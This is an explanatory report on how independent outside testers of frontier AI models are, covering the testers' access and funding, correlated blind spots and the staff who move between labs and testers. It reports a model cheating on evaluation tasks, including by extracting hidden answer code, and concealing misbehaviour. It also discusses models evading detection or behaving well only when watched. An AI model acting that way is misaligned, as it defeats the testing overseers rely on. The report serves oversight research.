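# Shared personnel, methods and tools between AI labs and outside testers

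## Who tests frontier AI from outside, and what their independence means

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before they release a model, their staff run evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do (such as help someone break into a computer network), what it tends to do unprompted, and what its safeguards prevent. Since 2023, some government institutes, nonprofits and commercial firms outside these companies have also run tests. They go by many names, including "third-party evaluator" and "external assessor", and "outside tester" here refers to all of them.

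A developer stands to gain or lose money and reputation with each release, so the public has grounds to discount its claims about its own model. Outside testers offer a second opinion, which adds most when they could notice what the developer overlooked. Many outside testers have former colleagues at the developers, use the same software and look for the same list of dangers, and sometimes they even use the same AI models for grading. Whether this matters depends on what "independent" means, and people use the word for several different things.

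### The testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a publicly funded part of the British government. It has built up its testing team since November 2023, at first under the name AI Safety Institute. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists four areas of work: misuse of AI for chemical, biological and cyber attacks; effects on society, such as manipulation; systems that act on their own; and the strength of safeguards. It also states that the science was too young for outside tests to certify a model as safe. Developers voluntarily give AISI access to models before release.

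Its American counterpart, a federal body inside the standards agency NIST, has had three names. The U.S. Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its remit is to make voluntary agreements with developers and to test for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Participation is still voluntary, including in the hacking tests that the Trump administration finalized in August 2026, as Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*.

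METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks by themselves. It is funded by donations and does not accept them from employees of frontier developers. It has taken no money from AI companies, though it uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models. METR also has a small contract with the European AI Office. AISI is among its funders, which matters to anyone counting AISI and METR as two separate opinions.

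Apollo Research, which began in London in 2023 on philanthropic grants, tests models for scheming, in which a model hides its aims from the people overseeing it. Redwood Research, a grant-funded nonprofit in Berkeley, develops and tests safeguards meant to hold even against a model that is trying to get around them. Irregular is a venture-funded security company that measures models' hacking ability, and its customers are AI developers. It is hard for outsiders to know what any of the three has agreed with a particular developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as a custom contract whose terms the public rarely sees.

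### One test, from invitation to publication

METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). The terms of the evaluation are public, so readers can see where a developer's views can influence an outside test.

The developer decides which outside testers to invite and how long they get. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Apollo and the AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. By AISI's own timings, that is long enough to run its lightest, fully automated tests, but checking and writing up the results brings the total to one or two weeks. Deep testing by human experts takes several weeks. At METR, only the researchers directly involved know about work on an unreleased model, and they use codenames (METR, 2026).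 This secrecy protects the developer's information, but it presumably also means that few colleagues can question the work while it is going on.

Then comes access. OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model, a "railfree" version (apparently one with safeguards removed) and the raw chain of thought, the working text a model writes before it answers. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, on biological risks, drew on a railfree variant too. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels for describing such arrangements:

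| Level | What the tester can do with the model | Information from the developer | Where it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send prompts and read outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought | Minimal | A minor update |
| AL2, grey-box | Also see some internals, such as activations or the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | A marked jump in capability |
| AL3, white-box | Examine all internals and train the model further | Comprehensive | A step change, or a release that hangs on the result |

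In the GPT-5.6 Sol test, METR had only black-box access to the model, through OpenAI's interface, although it received more than minimal information. Shallow access raises the risk of a false negative, where the model has a dangerous ability that the tester fails to draw out. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, and a proposed standard called AEF-1 asks for "sufficient" access.

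Outside testers can also be given access to the wrong thing. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI could not verify the final configuration of its safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said its own testers had confirmed the fix, but the public had only the company's word for this, which outside testing is meant to prevent.

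Along with access, OpenAI gave METR answers to a questionnaire and a setup guide for its Codex coding software, written for outside assessors. It also shared information about internal incidents and benchmark scores. Testers need this sort of help because a badly configured model looks weaker than it is. The information is also the developer's own account of how its model works best and what has gone wrong so far.

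METR chose the tasks from its own suite of software problems and ran them in its own agent harness, the software that lets a model take actions and see their results. (AISI writes its tests in Inspect, a framework it built and gives away.) But METR judged the model partly by OpenAI's standards, concluding that the model did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which defines which abilities would be dangerous and at what level.

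METR reports a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. This was hard to measure for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting the cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, while counting it as success gave more than 270. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It instead based its judgement that the model was not far beyond the state of the art on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Nobody at METR did anything improper, but without a robust measurement of its own, METR relied partly on the developer's numbers.

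Finally, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post. METR understood the review to be about confidentiality, and did not change its conclusions or tone because of it. It also told readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on non-public information, and that they should not consider the evaluation "robust formal oversight".

### What METR has and has not claimed to be

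METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release in early 2023. People began to call METR an auditor, but it later issued a correction saying that nobody should consider it to have "audited" either model. The projects were informal pilots or research collaborations. Non-disclosure agreements covered all of the work, so METR was neither free nor obliged to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally committed to using the findings in release decisions. The testers' access was also too limited for an audit. OpenAI had written that they could not train GPT-4 further and never had the version it later released.

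Much of this had changed by 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The companies had no right to approve the public text, but they could redact their own non-public information, and any of them could have silently left the project partway through. METR said it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment, because its work depends on good relations with the companies. The new terms did not become standard, and the GPT-5.6 Sol post a few months later needed OpenAI's approval.

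In September 2026 six companies signed a White House commitment that includes independent audits. Duball describes the arrangement as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The following month Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

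Two METR publications of November 5 show how far the new role reaches. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Its ability to publish that judgment shows that it has some freedom. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings relied on the redacted material. When a British parliamentary committee asked about that material, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to supply it, citing commercial sensitivity and the risk of speeding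 up other developers. He accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

METR was an informal collaborator in 2023. By late 2026 it had deep access and a public voice, but still had no power to compel anything. Some of its staff are wary of the terms "verifying" and "auditing." In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), then on METR's staff but writing in a personal capacity, argued that the science does not yet support these terms, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control.

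### Four kinds of independence

Most arguments about outside testers mix up four questions.

One question about independence is whether the tester's income depends on the developer. METR does well on this, apart from the free tokens it receives. Irregular sells to developers, so it has the same conflict of interest as any firm that checks its own customers. Anthropic treats financial independence as a basic requirement and wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally.

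Independence also depends on access. If the developer decides what a tester sees and for how long, the tester may be unable to examine what it wants to, even if it is solvent and honest. None of the testers above has a right to access.

Authority to publish is a separate part of independence, as the redacted METR assessment shows, and governments can limit it as well as companies. A publicly funded tester can therefore be independent of developers but still subject to political pressure. The US centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By then, it also had closer ties to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a plan to move three of its senior officials there, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials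 at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

The fourth kind of independence is independence of judgement. A tester has it if its people, methods and assumptions differ enough from the developer's to lead it to different mistakes. A tester can lack this kind even when it fully has the other three.

Outside testers who share training and tools with an AI lab can miss the same problems the lab missed, even if they are paid independently, have full access and are free to publish. Suppose a couple buying a new house pay their own inspector, who gets every key from the builder and may show the report to anyone. The inspector trained at the builder's firm and uses the same make of damp meter as the builder's foreman, which cannot read through bathroom tiles. The foreman has already missed a leak behind the shower, and the inspector misses it too.

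If two house inspectors use the same moisture meter and it cannot detect damp behind tiles, that damp is a *blind spot* for both, a kind of fault that a tester is unlikely to find because of how it looks or where it is. If they miss the same leaks more often than they would if their errors were independent, that is *correlated failure*. Two inspectors who each miss one leak in ten, for unrelated reasons, will both miss about one in a hundred, but with the same meter the figure could be close to one in ten. The meter is then a *common cause*, a single defect that makes several checks fail at once. Failures can also be correlated without a common cause, because two people may have learned to look in the same places. Each inspector also uses a *threat model*, an account of who or what could cause harm and by which steps, to decide what to check. If both believe that water comes in through the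 roof, both will search the attic and may miss leaks elsewhere.

Critics of METR tend not to separate independence of judgement from other kinds of independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and partly because of personal ties. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to step aside. This may be right as far as conflicts of interest go. But friendship mostly affects whether a tester will *report* a fault. A scrupulous tester can overcome it, but scruples don't help anyone find a fault that nobody thinks to look for.

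The GPT-5.6 Sol report gives an example of how this could happen. OpenAI told METR that it had caught the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour. METR found this reassuring, reasoning that a company able to catch those things would probably also catch worse ones, such as systematic power-seeking. The inference is reasonable, but it assumes that the worse faults would show up in the same kind of monitoring as the overt ones. METR acknowledged this difficulty, writing that if later models appeared better behaved, they might only have learned to evade detection, and that a traditional test before release could not tell whether they had. If the assumption is wrong, OpenAI and METR would both be mistaken, and neither the source of METR's funding nor its right to publish would reveal the error.

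## Why testers who think alike miss the same faults

Before an outside tester gets access to a model, the developer has usually tested it and fixed many of the faults it found. The remaining faults are disproportionately ones that the developer's staff had trouble seeing. An outside tester that has trouble seeing the same kinds of faults will find fewer of the remaining ones than its general record suggests. Software engineers worked out the size of this effect in the 1980s while studying a similar problem in aircraft and other safety-critical systems.

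Their problem came from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions at once and uses the majority answer. If the teams' errors were independent, the versions would fail together so rarely that this would be a cheap way to make very reliable software.

### Some faults are harder to find than others

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that programs written separately do not fail independently. They wrote θ(x) for the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input x. This proportion varies with the input, from almost none to most.

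*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies the same mathematics to people looking for faults in one finished program, which is closer to what AI testers do. Here x is a fault, and θ(x) is the probability that a tester with a given training and method fails to find it.

Take two such testers who work separately. The chance that both miss a particular fault is θ(x) times θ(x). Averaging over all the faults gives the chance that both miss a randomly chosen one:

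E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E stands for an average over faults, so E[θ] is one tester's overall miss rate. Its square is the probability that both testers miss a fault, assuming their misses are independent. Var(θ), the variance, measures how much the miss probability differs from fault to fault. A variance can't be negative, so two similar testers never do better than they would if their misses were independent. They do equally well only if every fault is equally hard to find, which seems unlikely for any real method of testing.

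The testers' results in this model are correlated even though the testers do not talk to each other, copy each other or share a broken tool. For any particular fault, the first tester's result does not affect the second's. The correlation arises because nobody knows in advance which faults are hard. If the first tester misses a fault, it is probably one of the hard ones, so the second tester is likely to miss it too.

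### An example with 100 faults

Suppose an AI model has 100 faults. Ninety are easy to find, and a tester misses each with probability 0.1. The other ten are hard, and the tester misses each with probability 0.9. On average, the tester misses nine easy faults and nine hard ones, or 18% of the total.

We can now add a second tester with the same strengths and weaknesses. If the two testers' misses were independent, both would miss the same 3.24% of faults (0.18 × 0.18). But on average they will both miss 0.9 of the easy faults (90 × 0.01) and 8.1 of the hard ones (10 × 0.81), or 9% of all faults. The difference of 5.76 percentage points is the variance term.

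If the first tester is the developer, it hands over a model with 18 faults, half of them hard to find. The outside tester finds nearly all of the nine easy ones and about one of the nine hard ones. It misses 18% of all faults but 50% of those the developer left behind. A third tester of the same kind would only reduce the share of faults that every tester misses from 9% to 7.4%.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to people who use different methods, A and B. The chance that both miss a random fault becomes:

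E[θA·θB] = E[θA]·E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The first term on the right is again the product of the two miss rates, which is what independence would give. The second is the covariance. It is positive if faults that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and zero if a fault's difficulty for A is unrelated to its difficulty for B. It is negative if faults that are hard for A tend to be easy for B and vice versa, in which case the pair does better than independence predicts.

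| Pair of testers | Miss rates | Both miss, if independent | Both actually miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same ten hard faults | 18% and 18% | 3.24% | 9% |
| Ten different hard faults each | 18% and 18% | 3.24% | 2.6% |
| One strong tester, and a weaker one who misses every fault with probability 0.3 | 18% and 30% | 5.4% | 5.4% |

In the second pair, 80 faults are easy for both testers and 20 are hard for one but easy for the other, so almost none are hard for both. In the third pair, the weaker tester's misses are unrelated to the stronger one's. Adding this weaker tester to the first leaves 5.4% of the faults undetected, compared with 9% when the second tester is strong but thinks like the first. The weaker tester remains the more useful second check as long as it misses fewer than half of all faults.

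### Forced diversity

In engineering, "forced diversity" means deliberately making two teams differ, for instance in their programming languages or testing methods, rather than only separating them. Airbus has used it in flight control software. A theoretical reason to prefer it is that teams that are only separated may still find the same things difficult.

Littlewood and colleagues proved a version of this for fault-finding. If using method A twice would leave as many faults as using method B twice, then using each once will leave fewer. They tried the model on data from psychologists studying railway signalling software, who had recruited 88 computer science students and trained half to check code by reading it and half to test the running program. The psychologists planted eight faults, taken from real signalling projects, in each of two programs. After exclusions, results remained from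 27 checkers and 36 testers.

The two groups tended to miss different faults. One fault got past 94% of the testers but only 15% of the checkers, and another got past 81% of the checkers but only 28% of the testers. From these individual miss rates, Littlewood and colleagues calculated that two checkers would both miss 24.4% of the faults and two testers 30.6%. Although checkers did better on average, a checker and a tester would both miss only 18.9%, slightly less than the 20.6% expected if their misses were independent.

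Wrong labels for sections of track were among the faults that checkers often missed. Engineers at the signalling firms had made mistakes both when they wrote these labels and when they independently checked a colleague's. This kind of overlap matters for AI testing when an outside tester makes a mistake similar to the developer's.

But combining two different methods is not always better than using one method twice. Littlewood and colleagues recalculated the figures for a hypothetical program in which half the faults involved track labels, which suited the testers. Two testers would then miss 19.2% of the faults, and a checker and a tester would miss 19.4%. The covariance was still negative, but the checkers had become so much weaker that two testers did slightly better.

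However, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) note in *Modelling software design diversity* that two inferior methods can beat a pair made from the two best ones if the inferior methods differ enough. A manager would need detailed figures to know whether they do, and usually doesn't have them. Littlewood and his colleagues also saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project.

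### The Knight–Leveson experiment

The best-known test of independence studied programmers rather than testers. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program. The program was part of a simple anti-missile system and had to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same written requirements and were told not to discuss the project with one another.

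Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases. They compared 241 results per case with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results in 99% of cases.

Knight and Leveson used each program's own failure rate to calculate how often two or more should fail on the same case by chance. Their figures imply about 126 such cases in a million. There were 1,255, and in two of them eight programs failed together. The result was about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, far more than the 2.33 needed to reject independence with 99% confidence.

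Programs could fail together even when their code differed. One part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two angles. Because the rest of their code differed, the mistake made one program fail in 231 cases and another in only 37, but the first also failed in all 37 of those.

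Knight and Leveson suggested two possible reasons why so many faults were shared. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Or people may make many individual mistakes but catch most of them in debugging, leaving mainly the misconceptions they share. The second explanation would be a problem for outside testers of AI, because they start after the developer has done its own debugging.

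Extra versions still helped in the experiment. When Knight and Leveson combined the programs in threes and let the majority decide, the average failure rate fell from about 7 in 10,000 to 4 in 100,000. But Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out that some groups of three did worse than some single programs.

### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at UCLA and a proponent of N-version programming, rejected the finding, as did three of his former students. Knight and Leveson (1990) quote their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics considered the problem too small and the testing inadequate, and complained of a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". They conjectured that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. They also cited their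 own experiment with six programs, in which they removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them.

Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA experiment had not tested statistically whether failures were independent. All of these experiments had used student programmers, and Knight and Leveson pointed out that their students' programs had lower failure rates than those in any UCLA experiment that had published its rates.

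The reply's most persuasive evidence is a separate NASA study of 20 programs, which also found that the programs did not fail independently. The study's programmers used a method close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part in the analysis. The critics may still have been right that a stricter process would reduce shared failures, but at the time nobody had run the controlled experiment that could show it. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence had failed for one application and said they did not know whether the result would extend to others.

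### The same experiment with AI programmers

Two studies from 2026 suggest that programs written by AI also fail together more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original anti-missile task to AI coding agents from several companies, in three programming languages. Forty-eight programs passed the initial 200 tests. In a million further test cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

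Many of the joint failures came from the same geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Programs in all three languages made this mistake. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

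*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used a wider range of tasks, with 12 AI models writing solutions to 224 programming problems. Having five programs vote gave only 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Prompting for unconventional solutions made almost no difference, so it was a poor substitute for using another model. The programs' failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows.

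Groups of programs from a single model were still fully correct slightly more often than mixed groups (94% against 91%), so a high gain from voting does not necessarily mean a high success rate. The single-model groups may have done better because the strongest models wrote more of the programs that passed the initial screening.

Both studies tested AI models as programmers, so they provide little direct evidence about models that grade other models. Other researchers have measured how much those graders agree. Voting also tolerates fewer errors than testing, because a vote goes wrong when most of the programs are wrong, while a single tester can expose a fault by finding and reporting it.

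### What the model leaves out

Sharing people, methods and tools can make each tester better, as OpenAI's setup guide may have done for METR, but the formulas treat each tester's ability as fixed. Suppose two testers who share nothing each miss 40% of faults, independently of each other. Together they miss 16%, which is worse than the 9% missed by the two like-minded testers in the example. To match that, each would have to miss only 30%. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off, in which debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse.

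The benefit of sharing depends largely on which faults it helps testers find. If a shared guide halves the chance of missing each easy fault but doesn't help with the hard ones, each tester's miss rate drops from 18% to 13.5%. The share of faults that both testers miss falls only from 9% to 8.3%, because nearly all of those faults are hard ones. Help with the hard faults would be far more useful, but a developer can't easily provide it if it has trouble seeing those faults itself.

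The 9% figure also assumes that the testers work separately. If they share a source of error, such as a defective script that both run and trust, the figure could rise to 18%.

Faults also differ in how serious they are. Littlewood and colleagues give a second version of their formulas that weights each fault by how often it makes the program fail. For AI models, one might want to weight faults by harm instead. A single hard fault, such as behaving well only when watched, could then outweigh the ninety easy ones.

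The largest gap in the data is that nobody appears to have published an estimate of θ for AI model testing, so the numbers in the example are only illustrative. An estimate would require many testers of the same kind to look for the same known faults. The railway study had 63 people and 16 planted faults, but a new frontier model gets a handful of outside testers, and nobody has a full list of its faults. Comparing two testers' findings can give an estimate of how many faults both missed, but the calculation requires an assumption about how independent the testers are.

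In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments cannot establish independence for software that must almost never fail. They also thought the other arguments for independence were too weak for engineers to treat it as an axiom.

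## Staff who move between developers, institutes and evaluators

Some people who built outside testing had led safety research at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Others have gone from testing models or advising governments to working with developers. People call movement between an industry and the bodies that check it a "revolving door", and usually worry that it leads to favouritism. If people learn at a developer which faults to look for, they may also carry its blind spots to their next job. But a former employee may know where the developer never looked, which would help a tester find the remaining faults.

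### Five careers

| Person | At developers | In government or at testers | Latest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Led teams at OpenAI and then DeepMind | AISI from April 2024, as research director and later chief scientist | Announced in 2026 that he would leave to start a research nonprofit |
| Paul Christiano | Led alignment research at OpenAI, 2017–2021 | Founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC); joined the US AI Safety Institute in 2024 | Joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026 |
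| Beth Barnes | Researcher at OpenAI | Led the ARC project that became METR | – |
| Collin Burns | Researcher at OpenAI and, from December 2024, Anthropic | Chosen to direct CAISI in April 2026 | Out after four days |
| Matt Clifford | – | Advised the British government on AI; chaired ARIA, a public research funder | Joined Anthropic in September 2026 |

Christiano has been involved in more of these organisations than anyone else in the table. At OpenAI he worked on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. His next organisation, ARC, started the testing project that became METR. METR's *Paul Christiano* profile lists him as a former technical adviser and board member.

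In 2024 Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. The Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* listed five new leaders, and only Christiano's biography included a job at an AI developer. The others came from universities, defence research and other parts of government. He was also the one whose job was to design and run the tests. His assumptions could therefore have shaped early testing at both METR and the US institute, even though the two had separate funding and staff.

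Paul Christiano was almost certainly still a government adviser, though no longer head of AI safety, when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit on September 9, 2026. Reports conflict on this. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) put his government role in the past tense. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported that he had left CAISI but still advised a government safety office. Christiano's own statement about the appointment does not mention a government job. The clearest evidence is the announcement from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. It said that he "is" a senior technical adviser at CAISI and would recuse himself there from all model evaluations and anything related to OpenAI, which suggests he still worked there. MATS's *Paul Christiano* profile, an undated page in his own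 words, also describes him as an adviser at CAISI.

The recusal reduces the conflict of interest, but it also prevents one of CAISI's most experienced testers from testing.

Clifford's move is less relevant to shared blind spots. Financial News reported that he stepped down as chair of ARIA on September 7 and joined Anthropic. It also listed several other people with government experience who now work for or advise developers. One is Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reports that he went there to lead a team on AI policy and the company's internal governance. People like Ball bring a developer contacts and political knowledge and may affect how governments regulate AI, but they didn't design the tests.

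No one appears to have systematically counted moves between developers and testers. Lists of well-known people who moved can't show whether five or fifty of a tester's hundred technical staff used to work at a lab. A useful count would record where each tester's technical staff had worked, what they did there and how many later went back.

### Like-minded before they were colleagues

Testers and developers may share assumptions partly because they attract similar people, not only because staff move between them. People who already believe that AI could cause a catastrophe are more likely than others to apply to a developer's safety team or an outside tester. If this selection explains most of the similarity, a tester could share a developer's assumptions without hiring from one, and a ban on such hiring would do little to reduce the similarity.

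There is some evidence of selection for shared concerns. In *Reflections on AISI*, written in 2026 as he prepared to leave, Irving praised the institute as the first place he had worked that was "so uniformly filled with people taking AI seriously". Serious colleagues are an advantage, but people who share the same concerns may also overlook the same things. Financial News, citing the Financial Times, reported that Christiano and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, were both involved in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long taken an interest in AI risk.

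Former staff can also differ from the colleagues they left, because people who leave a developer often disagree with it. Irving writes in *Why I joined AISI* that safety work at a lab also speeds up AI progress. He thought the benefits outweighed this in many cases, but he found the arguments "uneasy to live in day to day". Someone who leaves for such reasons may be keen to examine things that former colleagues did not. A survey of people who left and those who stayed could show which effect is stronger.

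### Irving's "AI lab blinders"

Working at a developer might also teach lasting habits. If so, people who recently arrived from a lab should think more like its staff than people who left years ago do, and the resemblance should be strongest on questions the lab treats as settled.

Irving has described such a habit in himself. When he left DeepMind in December 2023, he thought he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy, because most of the research he wanted to do seemed to require a developer's scale and access to the newest models. In *Reflections on AISI* he called this "a bad take" and attributed it, "uncharitably", to having had his "AI lab blinders on".

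Irving attributed the blinders partly to specialisation. Some research is easiest inside a company, such as experiments that need full-scale training or complete access to the most advanced model's internals. Company researchers specialise in it because they are well placed to do it, and then find it easy to believe that this research matters most. Irving also cited cultural preferences and "a dose of groupthink". He concluded that safety work inside companies covers "a fairly narrow space of available strategies", and that it is not clear these strategies will be enough.

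This is rare testimony from someone who led safety teams at two developers, and it gives critics of the revolving door good reason to worry. Irving didn't notice the assumption while he was at DeepMind, and he still held it when he left for AISI. If he had spent his first months there choosing what to test, he might have neglected whatever DeepMind neglected. But leaving helped him drop the assumption. After two years outside a developer, he saw far more room for independent research and planned to start an organisation to do some.

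Irving's account is limited as evidence. He was writing about which research to pursue, and someone with a narrow view of research can still be very good at spotting faults in a finished model. He was also about to found an independent research group, which gave him a reason to think well of independent research. And people who never lost their blinders would not have written a similar post.

AISI's research during his time there suggests that former lab staff do more than repeat what labs do. When the institute started to study AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing harm even if it is trying to, no developer had such protections. AISI's researchers had to invent some, so one team simulated the defences and another attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed their own control monitors.

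Christiano's career is a partial test of whether people stop seeing problems with methods they helped create. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned that companies' use of reinforcement learning to train agents to maximise reward could lead the agents to seek power, undermine human control and cover their tracks. His best-known invention is a form of reinforcement learning, so he is evidently able to criticise that family of methods. However, researchers had discussed this danger for years, so his warning is little evidence of whether he would notice faults that nobody has yet described.

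### Future jobs and old contracts

A tester who hopes to work for a developer might go easy on it. This leniency would probably show up in borderline judgments, in the wording of reports and in the months before the tester changes jobs. It would favor that developer over its rivals, whereas a habit of thought should affect the testing of every company's models. Researchers have measured how job prospects affect auditors and regulators in other fields, but there seem to be no comparable figures for AI testing.

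The AI cases do show that such hopes are realistic. Christiano went from running government tests of leading companies' models to sitting on the board of the parent body of one of them, OpenAI, and on its Safety and Security Committee. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Nothing suggests that Christiano was lenient towards OpenAI while in government. Checking would require comparing the government's judgements of OpenAI's models with its judgements of similar models from other companies.

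A former employer can also keep some power over a tester. Christiano also posted his statement on the forum LessWrong, and in the discussion below *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board*, readers asked what he had signed when he left OpenAI in 2021. He replied that he had signed the company's standard exit agreement, which included a promise not to disparage OpenAI, and that he had not addressed this publicly before. One reader cited a summary according to which the agreement also included a lifelong promise not to interfere with OpenAI's dealings with staff, suppliers and investors, and let the company cancel the value of a former employee's shares. Christiano disputed the summary's legal and practical analysis. He added that he had held no OpenAI equity when he joined the government and still held none. At least one reader found his explanation reasonable.

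OpenAI told former staff in 2024 that it would not enforce the non-disparagement clauses, but the public did not know that the official in charge of testing OpenAI's models had once promised not to criticise the company. Such a promise could discourage testers from talking about faults they found.

Christiano has publicly criticized the AI industry despite his ties to OpenAI. In his September statement, he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% for the next year and wrote that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to make the risk acceptable. Two months later, he spoke as a private citizen in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. By then his estimate for an AI takeover within a year was closer to 10%. He thought that security at the leading labs was too weak and that their risk assessment was probably not mature enough to detect when things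 started to go wrong. He said labs should stop their work on better algorithms "right now", in remarks quoted by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

Few outside critics have gone much further than that. But these criticisms were aimed at the whole industry, and Christiano wrote that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular. Readers on LessWrong also understood him to have softened his tone because he was now a director. A director may find it easier to say that all developers are reckless than that his own company's last safety test was poor.

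### One social circle

Friendships could affect testing because a tester may hesitate to embarrass a friend, and because friends who regularly discuss AI may come to have the same worries even if they have never shared an employer. Financial News, again citing the Financial Times, reported that Christiano, who was in charge of the US institute's tests, once lived with Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Christiano had also worked for OpenAI and founded the project that became METR. Until he joined the government in 2024, he was involved in the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic.

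Critics see this as typical. They say the people who fund AI safety, test models and run the labs belong to one circle, whose members share houses and offices and move between one another's organisations. They argue that people who choose to live and work together are more likely than strangers to think alike, which does not depend on showing that any particular friendship has corrupted a test. They add that outsiders have little other evidence to judge by, because so much of what passes between labs and testers is confidential.

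Defenders of the testers call this guilt by association. They point out that many people disagree with their housemates, and that financial regulators hire from banks because people who have worked there know how banks work. They would rather judge testers by their decisions. Critics reply that outsiders can't easily judge those decisions, since people can withhold information.

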